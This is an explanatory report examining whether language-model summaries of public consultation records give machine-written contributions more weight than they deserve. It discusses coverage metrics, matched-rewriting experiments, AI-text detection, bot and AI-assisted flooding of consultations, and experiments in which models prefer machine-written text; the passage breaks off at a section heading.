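# Whether language model summaries overweight machine-written contributions in mixed records

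## What overweighting means and how it could be measured

In a public consultation, a government publishes a proposal or a set of questions and invites anyone to answer in writing. Large consultations bring in thousands of free-text answers, and officials have begun to condense them with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Respondents use the same systems to write. The result is a mixed record, in which some contributions are written by people and others wholly or partly by language models. Transcripts of deliberations and peer reviews of scientific papers can be mixed records too. The question is whether a language model's summary of such a record gives the machine-written contributions more weight than their content justifies. No published experiment has tested this directly, so the evidence has to come from related experiments, and their relevance depends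 a good deal on what "more weight" means.

Summarizing Canada's 2025–2026 consultation on its national AI strategy meant leaving out nearly everything people wrote. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) reports that 11,383 Canadians sent in over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. The federal department in charge sorted the responses with several language models, had staff review the sorting at several stages, and used the output in drafting its report. On education and skills, one of eight policy areas, there were about 2,500 usable English answers, and the official summary is six sentences long.

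Suppose several hundred of those answers came from a chatbot. Some respondents may have typed a single line and pasted back the chatbot's draft, while others may have written the whole answer and asked only for a polish. The summarizer (the model, or the pipeline built on one, that turns the record into a summary) receives both kinds alongside answers written without a chatbot. It overweights machine-written contributions if they get more of the summary than equivalent human-written contributions would, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as equivalent.

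### Where a preference could enter

The simplest summarizer puts every contribution into one prompt and asks for a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a benchmark of 18 models on opinions from US participants, uses this method, with 10 to 300 opinions in a prompt and 1,000 for two of its questions. Any preference the model has takes effect in a single step, which leaves no intermediate output to inspect. The benchmark's summaries improved as the number of opinions grew to about 100 and then stopped improving, so a larger prompt doesn't guarantee that the model takes more of the opinions into account.

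When a record is too long for one prompt, the model has to process it in pieces. *BooookScore* (2023), a study of book-length summarisation, describes two ways to do this. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises each chunk separately, then merges neighbouring summaries until only one remains. In incremental updating, the model goes through the chunks in order and revises a running summary after each one, compressing it whenever it exceeds a length limit.

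A summarizer's preference would affect contributions quite differently under these two procedures. Under hierarchical merging, the summarizer compares human and machine prose only in the first round. After that, everything is in its own words, so a preference for machine phrasing has no further effect. A preference for the kind of content that models tend to produce would still apply in each round, and its effect would compound. If such points survive each round with probability 0.6 and other points with probability 0.5, 22% of the former and 12.5% of the latter remain after three rounds. Under incremental updating, human and machine prose compete at every step, because each raw human contribution is weighed against a running summary that a model wrote.

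A summarizer may also be given only part of the record. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), another study of books, sends a search system one query per aspect of the story and has the model summarize the results. An official could search a record for "objections on grounds of cost" in the same way. The model never reads what the search leaves out, so no instruction to it can correct a search ranking that favors machine-written contributions.

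British civil servants have another kind of tool, based on theme mapping, in which a model assigns each contribution to one or more themes so that the themes can be counted. *Consult*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is a chain of prompts. A model labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, then processes the answers in batches sorted by that label and lists the topics in each batch. Further prompts merge the lists, remove near-duplicates and reword the topics neutrally. The model then assigns every answer to the topics it touches and gives a reason. The UK government has evaluated a separate tool for transport consultations. Several models extract the main themes, along with rare ones called "golden insights", and people validate the list before the mapping starts.

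The steps before counting might favour machine-written contributions, even though the counting itself does not. The list of themes could follow the machine-written answers, because their points often come already labelled. An answer that states three points explicitly is also easier to assign to three themes than a rambling one that implies them. The way the results are displayed matters too. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, ran 4,322 submissions on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act through a model that had to attach a verbatim quotation to every topic it found, and got 15,368 topic annotations. Their dashboard shows how many submissions raise each topic, how many times it comes up, and one representative quotation. A submission that makes many points adds far more to the count of mentions than to the count of submissions, and the quotation presents the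 topic in one submission's words.

### Inclusion, prominence, wording and volume

A teacher writes to the Canadian consultation that AI will destroy the teaching profession. Another respondent submits a chatbot's paragraph, which warns that rapid adoption may displace educators without adequate transition support. The summary could favour the chatbot's paragraph in several ways.

The summary could mention transition support and leave out the teacher's concern. If this happens across the record, a larger share of the machine-written contributions than of the human ones will appear in the summary, which is an effect on inclusion. The summary could instead include both but give transition support its opening sentence and the end of the profession half a clause, which is an effect on prominence. Or it could treat the two as one concern and report that "respondents sought transition support for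 educators". A count of included contributions would still count the teacher's, but the wording comes from the chatbot, and an official reading it would see a request for a programme rather than alarm about the end of the profession.

Overweighting in inclusion, prominence and phrasing needs to be measured separately. Inclusion can be measured by the share of contributions to which at least one claim in the summary can be traced, prominence by the number of words their points receive and where those points appear, and phrasing by the overlap in wording between the contributions and the summary. A summarizer could include human and machine-written contributions at equal rates and still rewrite them all in a model's vocabulary.

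Volume is a different problem. One person with a chatbot can send 400 differently worded answers, and a summarizer with no preference between answers would then give that person 400 shares of the summary. Whether it should depends on who counts as a voice, and removing every bias from the model would not settle that. Removing duplicates helps only in crude cases, because a filter that compares words will miss a campaign in which a model rephrases the same letter for each sender. Mahajan dropped answers whose vocabulary was almost identical to another answer's (a similarity above 0.95), which removed two answers in each of the two policy areas he examined.

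### The coverage score

Measuring inclusion requires a number for how well a summary captures a given contribution. The usual tool is an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. One can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space with many dimensions (3,072 in Mahajan's work). Cosine similarity compares two arrows by the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, which means roughly that the texts are unrelated.

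Write eᵢ for the embedding of contribution i and sⱼ for the embedding of sentence j of the summary. The coverage of contribution i, in the form that Mahajan used to audit two of the Canadian summaries, is

c(i) = maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

A contribution's coverage is its similarity to the closest summary sentence. If its similarities to the six sentences are 0.22, 0.31, 0.64, 0.40, 0.18 and 0.35, its coverage is 0.64. Mahajan counts a contribution as excluded when its coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of contributions fall below that line whatever the summary contains, so which contributions are excluded is much more informative than how many.

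The score takes little compute and can be run on thousands of contributions, but it can miss serious differences in meaning, such as negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One well-known embedding model gave the paraphrase a similarity of 0.89 and the negation 0.94. Of nine models, eight scored the negation as closer than the paraphrase and the ninth scored them equally. Longer sentences can have the same problem. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants and its negation have a similarity of 0.98.

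Embedding models handle stance little better. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, asked embedding models for arguments on a stated side of a claim. Before any extra training, 39.7% of the results from the best overall model were on the right topic but the wrong side. A summarizer that relies on this kind of search has the same problem. Training cut the wrong-side share to 2% on similar data, but more of the results were off topic. So a contribution against a policy can get a high coverage score because of a summary sentence in favour of it.

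Because the score takes a maximum, it does not measure emphasis. A contribution that the summary mentions in passing can score as high as one that supplies its headline, and a contribution that makes four points may score well because the summary covers one of them. Mahajan adds that the score does not distinguish exclusion from fair abstraction. For example, "AI will destroy the teaching profession", summarised as "concerns about job displacement", gets a middling score, and a person has to judge whether something was lost. Mahajan therefore treats low coverage only as a reason to investigate.

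Mixed records pose a further problem because the summary is itself machine-written. If an embedding captures style as well as topic, machine-written contributions will look better covered because their style resembles the summary's, even when the summary reports everyone's points equally.

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of these problems. Its method uses a language model to split the summary into claims that each state a single fact. A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, then estimates, for each claim, the probability that some passage of a given document implies it. The average over all claims is the document's coverage. A passage that contradicts a claim does not imply it, so negation and stance affect the score. Asking a general-purpose language model to grade coverage instead may be unreliable.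 In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the best such grader reached a correlation of only about 0.20 with human ratings, against 0.48 for a small model trained on those ratings. A language model judge may also have the same preference that is being tested.

### A worked example

Take a record of 100 contributions, 40 of them machine-written, and a summary that makes 20 claims. Assume that an auditor can trace each claim to exactly one contribution (real claims often have several parents). Twelve claims trace to machine-written contributions. These make up 0.40 of the record and supply 0.60 of the summary, and the ratio is

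0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

Machine-written contributions appear to supply 50% more of the summary's claims than their share of the record would predict. But a single summary is weak evidence. If a summarizer drew its 20 claims at random, with every contribution equally likely each time, 12 or more would come from machine-written contributions about one time in eighteen.

There is a bigger problem. Suppose that machine-written contributions make four distinct points each and human-written ones two. The 40 machine-written contributions then hold 160 points, the 60 human-written ones hold 120, and the machine-written share of all points is 160/280, or about 0.57. The ratio becomes

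0.60 / 0.57 ≈ 1.05

and the overweighting has all but vanished. The summarizer did nothing different between the two calculations. It may simply have been drawing on points, of which the machine-written contributions had more.

The 1.05 figure doesn't rule out overweighting either. Perhaps two of the four points in each machine-written answer are padding that a careful reader would skip. The fair share would then be lower than 0.57, and the summarizer would again appear to favor machine-written answers. One could also adjust for length, topic and how clearly each answer is laid out. Each adjustment depends on a judgement about which differences should matter, and no set of adjustments can cover every difference.

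### Matched rewriting

An experiment can get out of this by making the differences go away. In matched rewriting, each contribution exists in two versions with the same content, one in a person's words and one in a model's. The experimenter tosses a coin for each contribution to decide which version enters the record, runs the summarizer, and measures coverage. The quantity to estimate (the estimand, in statistical language) is a difference in mean coverage:

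τ = mean of c(i) when i enters in its machine version − mean of c(i) when i enters in its human version

Because a coin flip determines which contributions appear in machine wording, they match those in human wording, on average, in topic, stance, number of points and everything else that the rewriting doesn't change. If τ is above zero, the difference in wording is therefore the cause.

Overweighting has to be measured over many records and repeated runs, and the difference must still favor one side after averaging. Li and colleagues make this point about fairness measures in general. Their measure for a single summary, Equal Coverage, records the size of the gap between groups but not its direction, so a system that always leans one way can score the same as one that leans both ways equally often. Their second measure, Coverage Parity, distinguishes the two by averaging signed gaps over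 a whole collection of summaries. A placebo comparison with randomly assigned groups is also useful. When *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* split opinions at random, representation differed between the groups by 0.001 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any claimed effect should be well above the difference that random grouping produces in the same data.

Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, kept the text of 182 public comments fixed and varied only the name and occupation of the supposed author, whereas matched rewriting keeps the author's points fixed and varies the text. Only occupation changed the summaries consistently. Some individual names also had an effect, but with no steady pattern by race. Kim and colleagues had each comment summarised separately, so their study could not test whether some comments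 crowd out others, which is the concern with a mixed record.

Space in a summary is limited, so when one contribution gains, others lose. In a record that is half machine-worded, τ therefore adds together what the machine versions gained and what the human versions lost. If every contribution were rewritten by machine, the advantage would disappear because there would be no human-worded contributions left to compare against. A result from a half-and-half record does not carry over to a record with 5% machine text, so an experimenter would have to vary the proportion of machine text.

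Models tend to tidy text when they rewrite it, which can add or remove a point and spoil the comparison, so someone has to check that the two versions match. Their length must either be held equal or be accepted as part of what makes a version machine-written. The coverage score also must not favor a version because its wording resembles the summary's. One remedy is to score coverage of both versions against the same neutral checklist of points, so that any difference in score comes from the summary.

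Matched rewriting isolates something closer to the effect of polishing than the effect of drafting. A person who lets a chatbot draft an answer from a single line may submit arguments they would never have made, and there is no human version of those arguments to compare with.

### Rival standards of fair weight

This still leaves open what the fair share was. Removing repeats from the example's 280 points might leave 50 distinct arguments, 16 from the machine-written contributions (which repeat one another a great deal) and 34 from the human-written ones. A government lawyer might then judge 20 of the 50 to be substantive, 12 of them machine-written and 8 human-written, and these might be the same 20 that appear in the summary.

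| What carries equal weight | Machine-written share of the record | Machine-written share of the summary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | 40 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 1.50 |
| Each point, repeats included | 160 of 280 | 12 of 20 | 1.05 |
| Each distinct argument | 16 of 50 | 12 of 20 | 1.88 |
| Each substantive argument | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 1.00 |

The same summary is badly skewed or perfectly fair, depending on the row.

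Equal weight per person treats the consultation somewhat like a poll, and counts of how many submissions raise a theme tend to do the same. The first row assumes one contribution per person. If a single sender had submitted 30 of the 40 machine-written contributions, 11 of 71 people would have supplied 60% of the summary, and the ratio would be 3.9. Early work on fair summaries also focused on numerical shares. In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) examined whether summaries made of selected tweets represented social groups equally or in proportion to their share of the data. In their dataset of tweets about an allergy drug, men had written 38% and women 62%, so a summary drawn half from each meets the equal standard but not the proportional one. Yet women in that data reported serious side effects, including heart palpitations, that men did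 not. It is not obvious that a reader who wants to know about the drug should care about either proportion.

Li and colleagues object to proportional shares because people repeat each other. In their example, 67% of a product's reviews are positive and mostly about the same two topics, while the 33% that are negative are spread evenly over four others. A proportional summary has to repeat one of the positive points. They prefer to ask whether documents from each group are equally likely to be covered. One sentence can cover any number of reviews that agree, so this measure depends somewhat less on how many people contributed and more on how many different arguments they made.

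US rulemaking goes furthest in that direction. Federal agencies must invite comments on most proposed rules, and the Supreme Court has held that an agency must consider and respond to the "significant" ones. Cultural Heritage Partners (2026), a law firm, advises commenters that agencies have to answer distinct arguments, not individual comments, and need not give an argument more weight because many people made it. The *Commenter's Checklist* on the government's comment site states, "The comment process is not a vote". By this standard, the shares in the table hardly matter. The summary would fail if it left out any significant argument, whether a person or a machine wrote it, but a ratio of 3 would be acceptable if every significant argument were included.

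The law on how much the number of comments should count is less settled than the checklist implies. In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), which advises agencies on procedure, the Administrative Conference of the United States covers mass and computer-generated comments but expressly declines to say what consideration, if any, the number of comments on one side should get. It also defines a computer-generated comment as one whose substantive content comes from software, so a comment that a model only polished falls outside the definition. The Conference suspected that the informational value of computer-generated comments would be limited, "or at least different", but it wrote that before the public had chatbots that could make arguments.

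Matched rewriting largely avoids the disagreement between these standards because its two versions come from the same person and make the same arguments with the same substance. A summarizer that covers one version better than the other therefore violates every standard in the table. The only remaining defence is that the machine version is clearer and that clearer writing deserves more weight. According to the checklist for commenters, a comment that "clearly communicates and supports its claims" is likelier to have an impact. Anyone who accepts that defence for human readers still has to decide whether it applies to a summarizer, which can read the unpolished version perfectly well.

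## Observations of machine-written text in consultations and reviews

Experimenters who use matched rewriting know the origin of the contributions they start with, but officials reading a real record don't know which contributions a model wrote. Every figure for the machine-written share of a real record is therefore an estimate, and the published estimates count quite different things. One estimate that made headlines in October 2026 covered 76% of the responses to a British consultation, but none of those responses seems to contain text from a language model.

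### The UK's smoking and vaping consultation

In October 2023 the UK's health department consulted the public on banning tobacco sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards and restricting vapes. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), 118,756 responses arrived in eight weeks. The department judged that automated programs had submitted 90,835 of them, deemed those fraudulent and analysed the other 27,921. Three years later two public health researchers, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, revisited the case in a short report in the journal *Tobacco Control*. Some press coverage of the report attributed the automated responses to AI. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, told doctors that "artificial intelligence bots" had created them.

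The material the department released to the researchers under freedom of information law suggests something much cruder. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that every flagged response contained only multiple-choice selections. The form had 71 questions, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, and 27 free-text boxes. All but two of the flagged responses answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. A short script can produce such responses without a language model. Maani and Gilmore do not state what technology the senders used, and the press release from Gilmore's university, the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), refers to automated and bot-generated responses but not to AI.

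A summarizer would have found nothing to read in the invalid responses, but counting them would have distorted the percentages. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, whereas 79.6% of valid responses supported them. This is the simplest form of the volume problem, and it would have been just as bad without a summary.

The case also provides very little information about the 27,921 responses that the department kept. The department checked for answers that did not fit the route a person takes through the form, and for duplicates sent in quick succession from a few internet addresses. ChatGPT was almost a year old by then, and anyone who pasted a paragraph from it into one of the 27 boxes would have passed, because the checks did not assess how a response read. Maani and Gilmore also could not verify the flagging, because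 the department refused to release the metadata.

### A tobacco company's writing tool

The European Commission's 2026 consultation on stricter tobacco rules drew a large amount of machine-written text. It received more than 80,000 responses, while 97% of such consultations receive fewer than a thousand. The Dutch outlets Pointer and NOS traced much of the surge to a tool run by Philip Morris International. According to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026), posters in tobacco shops carried a code that customers could scan. The tool then asked them multiple-choice questions and offered to write a first-person text they could send to the Commission.

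The company and a French campaign group disagree about how much of the resulting text was the customers' own. According to Torbidoni (2026), in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation*, the company says users kept full control because they could edit the text and decide whether to send it. The campaign group, the National Committee Against Smoking, reports in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) that users chose from eleven "important aspects", only one of which favoured stricter rules. It adds that in at least 50 cases the tool inserted arguments against regulation that the user had not selected. The group has its own interest in the matter, but a tool that turns a few ticked boxes into a finished letter has drafted that letter by any sensible definition, even if the sender could have changed it afterwards.

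Pointer ran about 65,000 responses from fifteen countries through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. Pangram classified about 22,500 of them (35%) as written entirely by AI. The share was 71% among the 786 Dutch responses and 68% among those from France. Some accounts give an overall figure of 30%, which may be a share of all 80,000 responses to the consultation, since 22,500 is 28% of that total.

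The posters, the website and the abnormal volume all support the detector's numbers. But Pointer's 35% includes people who used a chatbot independently as well as people who used the company's tool. It excludes people who wrote a response and had a model tidy it up, unless the changes were so extensive that Pangram classified the result as machine-written.

### Flooding of public bodies

Cases like this are part of a wider pattern that *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) calls agentic flooding, in which AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public body and strain its capacity. The paper's definition of agents includes ordinary chatbots as well as software that logs in and files forms by itself. In almost all of its cases, a model wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand.

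The cases come from a scan of public services in 12 countries, done with the help of language models and checked by people. A service counted as a case only if there was a plausible way for AI to make submitting easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 qualified. They include local plan consultations in the UK, public comments on environmental impact assessments in Germany, and Japan's consultations on its energy plan, where the authorities blocked some submissions by IP address.

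The collection is good evidence that people are sending machine-written text to governments in many places, but it doesn't estimate what share of submissions is machine-written. Officials made the attribution to AI in 69% of the cases, and an official who notices a change in the style of letters may be right about the cause without having measured anything. Some of the volume series began to rise before ChatGPT existed. However, the third condition excludes every surge that nobody has publicly blamed on AI, so the true number of cases is probably higher. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal or quantitative claim.

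They coded 90% of the cases as involving more complex requests and 60% as involving more requests, with half involving both. Chatbots thus usually make submissions longer and more elaborate, and often more numerous too. Some letters to German social courts ran past 4,000 pages. In a quarter of the cases, the government responded by introducing its own AI tools, including one to analyse sentiment across comments on English local plans. Machine-written submissions are therefore one reason officials adopt summarizers, and the records most likely to be summarized this way may be the ones with the most machine text.

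Well-documented examples from American rulemaking are scarcer. None of the ten cases that Schmitz and colleagues describe individually involves American rulemaking, and the one American case concerns challenges to voter registrations. Mass commenting in the US predates chatbots. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. A single proceeding on internet regulation in 2017 drew about 25 million comments, many from campaigns that gave people a template to submit with little or no change.

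### How to estimate the share

Analysts can estimate how much of a record is machine-written in two ways. They can classify each text with a document-level detector such as Pangram and count those flagged as machine-written, or they can estimate the share for the whole record from its vocabulary, without classifying individual texts.

A detector makes two kinds of error. Let s be the share of machine-written texts that it flags and f the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. If the true machine-written share is α, the share it flags is

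m = α·s + (1 − α)·f

which gives α = (m − f) / (s − f). Suppose, purely for illustration, that s is 0.90 and f is 0.05. A record in which the detector flags 35% then has a true share of 0.30/0.85, also about 35%, because the two errors nearly cancel. In a record with a low share they don't. Take 1,000 contributions of which 50 are machine-written. The detector flags 45 of those and about 48 of the 950 human ones, so it reports 9% instead of 5%, and most of the people it flags wrote their own text.

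An analyst who knows s and f can correct the total but not the individual labels, which are needed to audit summaries. If machine-written contributions in that record had coverage scores 0.10 higher than human ones, the measured gap between flagged and unflagged contributions would be about 0.05, because half of the flagged group is human.

That calculation assumes that errors fall at random, which they don't. Many detectors rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Low perplexity means predictable text, which people also write, especially when they keep to common words and stock constructions. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that several detectors often misclassified English essays by second-language writers as machine-written. The literature review in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) lists bias against particular groups of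 writers among the known weaknesses of detectors, along with failures on paraphrased text, translated text and text unlike the kinds their makers used. Detectors have changed since 2023, and the old error rates should not be applied to Pangram. But an error rate from English essays would be a poor guide to a consultation in fifteen countries, which includes many languages and many people writing in their second or third.

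Such errors can bias a study of overweighting as well as add noise to it. If a summarizer gives more weight to predictable prose, whoever wrote it, it will also give more weight to the predictable human contributions that the detector flags by mistake. The flagged group will then look overweighted even though authorship itself has no effect on the weighting.

The vocabulary method, which Liang and another group of colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids labels altogether. It treats the record as a mixture. Models use some words far more often than people do, so the frequency of those words in the record shows how much of each ingredient it contains. Suppose a word appears in 2% of human texts and 12% of model texts. If it appears in 5% of the record, then

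0.05 = (1 − α)·0.02 + α·0.12

and α is 0.30. One word would be a fragile basis, so the real method uses many. It first estimates how probable each text (or sentence) x is under human writing, P(x), and under model writing, Q(x), from reference collections of each kind. It then picks the α that makes the whole record most probable, by maximising

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)·P(x) + α·Q(x)]

Language models had substantially modified an estimated 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews written for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release.

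The method pools weak signals from thousands of texts, so it can estimate a total quite well even when no single text could be classified with confidence. But it depends heavily on the reference collections. If people have picked up the telltale word from chatbots and now use it in 3% of their own texts, the estimate of α for the same record falls from 0.30 to 0.22. Peer review suits the method because conferences have years of reviews from before ChatGPT on much the same questions. A consultation on disposable vapes has no such archive, so an analyst would have to use human text from other consultations and risk mistaking a difference in topic for a difference in authorship.

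Neither approach deals well with human writing that a model has polished. A binary detector has to label such text as either human-written or machine-written. The mixture method counts text that a model has "substantially modified", which includes both heavily reworked human drafts and paragraphs that the model wrote from scratch. It also cannot identify individual contributions, so it cannot be used to check whether the machine-written ones reached the summary.

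### Differences in form

Officials first notice that machine-written submissions are longer. In November 2026, TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported that complaints to UK councils and other authorities had grown in number and length, which public servants blamed mainly on chatbots. It also mentioned a characteristic error, in which a chatbot's letter may cite sources that don't exist or aren't relevant to the case. These letters are fluent and lack the spelling and grammar mistakes that make a hurried human letter look unreliable.

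*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people wrote with suggestions from a language model. Their writing became more predictable, with shorter sentences and more stock phrases, and it took on the tone of the suggestions. Most of those experiments used tools that complete a sentence as the writer types, which is closer to assisted writing than to a chatbot producing a finished letter. Such tools could shorten sentences even while chatbots make documents longer.

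Readers seem to prefer text written with a language model's help. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) asked participants to write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a model and some without. Reviewers consistently rated the assisted comments higher for quality, whatever the writer's education. Writers found the task easier with help but did not report understanding the policy any better. Education remained the strongest predictor of understanding.

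They see the higher ratings as an opportunity for people with less education, whose comments might now be good enough for policymakers to take seriously. That is a fair reading, but the result could also be read as a warning. The quality of a comment used to be some evidence of how well its author understood the proposal, and it is weaker evidence when a model has helped. The experiment doesn't decide between these readings, because the ratings would have risen whether the model put the participant's own point into clear English or supplied a better one.

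If human reviewers rate AI-assisted comments higher, an official summarising the record might also give those comments extra space. A language model that favours machine-written contributions would then be reproducing a human preference, whether sound or mistaken. An audit would need to compare its summaries with ones written by people before attributing the overweighting to the model.

### Differences in substance

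Chatbots also tend to make different points from the ones people make. The best evidence comes from the benchmark that Spangher and colleagues built on their collection of American comments. They used language models to break the comments into 13.6 million claims, each a specific statement about an existing or hypothetical provision of a rule. They then gave models a proposed rule, asked how it should change, and compared the claims in the answers with those in the comments that people and organisations had sent.

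Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched real comments. The models criticised the proposals broadly but in general terms, with few of the citations, technical details and first-hand experiences found in human comments. For most models, the feedback overlapped most with comments from government and industry and least with those from labour unions. It matched up to 68% of the government commenters' claims and as little as 26% of the unions'. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not remove the skew.

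Spangher and colleagues found that model-written comments came closest to the claims of government and industry, but they agreed with every group less than human comments did, and most of their content matched no real comment. The researchers generated the test comments rather than collecting them from citizens, and the benchmark measures what the model contributes when the user has not specified what to say. A person who asks a chatbot to object to a rule on behalf of their union will get a union's objection, and Philip Morris's customers got the objections that the company had built into its tool. A language model also judged whether two claims matched. Its verdicts agreed with a human check in 87% of cases, but the check covered only 52 pairs.

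Machine-written comments are general, and any short summary has to generalise, so these comments will tend to get higher coverage scores even if the summariser treats human and machine text alike. Suppose a dairy farmer writes that a 30-day reporting deadline falls in the middle of calving, when nobody on the farm has an hour to spare, and someone else submits a chatbot-written comment in favour of flexibility for small businesses. A fair one-sentence summary of both would be that small operators wanted more flexible deadlines, which is much closer to the chatbot's comment than to the farmer's.

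The farmer's comment is probably more useful for rulemaking, because agencies do adopt specific wording from the public. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies took wording for the final rule directly from about 11% of the comments matched to a modified provision and 26% of those matched to a newly added one. A summary that replaces the calving season with "flexibility" omits the detail an official could have acted on.

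Even within a single text, it is unclear which ideas are the writer's and which are the model's. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. An assistant built on GPT-3, an older model, offered a continuation whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, and the researchers had instructed it to take a side. Topics it suggested were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. People therefore also wrote about the suggested topics in their own words. In interviews with 19 further participants, writers described judging the suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, but they felt in full control throughout.

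The assistant was deliberately opinionated, so its effect is easier to see than an ordinary tool's would be. The experiment shows that suggestions steer people towards particular topics. It does not show whether a whole population of writers with similar assistants would raise fewer topics, though this could easily happen. The immediate problem for a mixed record is that any detector will classify an essay as human if a person typed the words, even if a model supplied the topics. If a summarizer favours the points that models tend to make, it will favour this essay too, and a comparison between human and machine-written contributions would then understate the preference.

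### Why a comparison of shares is not enough

In the European tobacco consultation, a company recruited many of the senders through shops that sell its products, supplied most of the arguments, and had a model write the text. Machine-written responses therefore differed from the rest in who sent them, which side they took and how they read. A hypothetical record of 1,000 responses shows how this affects a comparison of shares. In it, 350 responses are machine-written and 90% of those oppose the new rules, while 40% of the 650 human-written responses do. The summarizer ignores authorship, but its summary captures 60% of the responses against the rules and 40% of those in favour, because the opponents repeat one another and one sentence covers many of them.

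| | Against the rules | In favour | Captured by the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written (350) | 315 | 35 | 203, or 58% |
| Human-written (650) | 260 | 390 | 312, or 48% |

Machine-written responses come out ten percentage points ahead even though nothing in the system favors them. Comparing opponents only with opponents removes the gap here because the example has only one complication. In a real record, the analyst would also adjust for length, how general the points are and who sent them, and would soon have too few comparable cases. In the Netherlands, where Pangram classified 71% of the responses as AI-written, few unassisted letters from vapers may be left for comparison, and the people who still wrote their own may be unusual in other ways.

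Some adjustments, such as controlling for clarity, would remove part of the effect under study. Using a language model to write a contribution makes it clearer and more orderly. If a summarizer favours machine-written contributions for that reason, an analyst who compares only equally clear contributions will not detect the preference.

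## Experiments in which a model chooses between human and machine-written text

Researchers can separate the effect of authorship from the other differences that accompany it in a real consultation by having a person and a model each describe the same item, then asking another model to choose between the two descriptions. If models pick the machine-written description much more often than people do, the likely cause is the way it is written. Researchers have done this with product listings, paper abstracts, film plots, news summaries and résumés. None of the experiments below used consultation responses.

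### Products, paper abstracts and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models then wrote their own descriptions: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the open-weight models Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B.

The models received different source material for each type of item. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, leaving out "any flavor text or prose", and the models wrote from the title and that list. For papers, they received the full text without its abstract, along with a word limit, because their abstracts otherwise ran two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, they received only the title and year and had to supply the plot from memory.

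The same five models were then shown a human and a machine description of the same item, without being told who had written either, and asked to recommend one. Each pair appeared twice, with the order reversed the second time. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, also chose between the descriptions in the pairs with text by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing who had written which.

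| Item | Author of the machine text | People chose the machine text | Models chose the machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues compare models' choices with human choices because a model that picks GPT-4's product text 89% of the time may be picking the better text. They treat the human rate as a plausible upper limit on what real quality could explain, and count only the excess over that rate as bias. For GPT-4's texts, the excess is 53 percentage points on products, 17 on abstracts and 12 on films.

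The product figure is quoted most often, but it is probably the least useful one for a consultation. The machine descriptions contained only the details kept in the feature list, while the sellers' descriptions kept their flavour text, which people may have liked. The result could therefore reflect a preference about content as well as wording. In a consultation, the closest equivalent to flavour text is a personal story, such as the dairy farmer's account of calving season. Abstracts are closer to argued prose, and the excess is much smaller for them.

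The human baseline is also small, with only six assistants per category, and Laurito and colleagues themselves call it preliminary. It can't be applied to policy comments, because Arsenault and Kreps's reviewers already leaned towards comments written with a model's help. Less of a summarizer's preference for such comments would therefore exceed the human preference.

One feature of the design probably makes the preference look smaller than it is. Several models tended to pick whichever description came first: Llama did so 73% of the time on products, and GPT-4 did so 73% of the time on films. Showing both orders stops this habit from favouring either author, but it pulls the totals towards 50%. Take a model that picks the first text 80% of the time whatever it contains, and in the remaining 20% picks the machine text nine times in ten. Its overall rate is

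0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

which looks like a mild preference.

### Shared preference and self-preference

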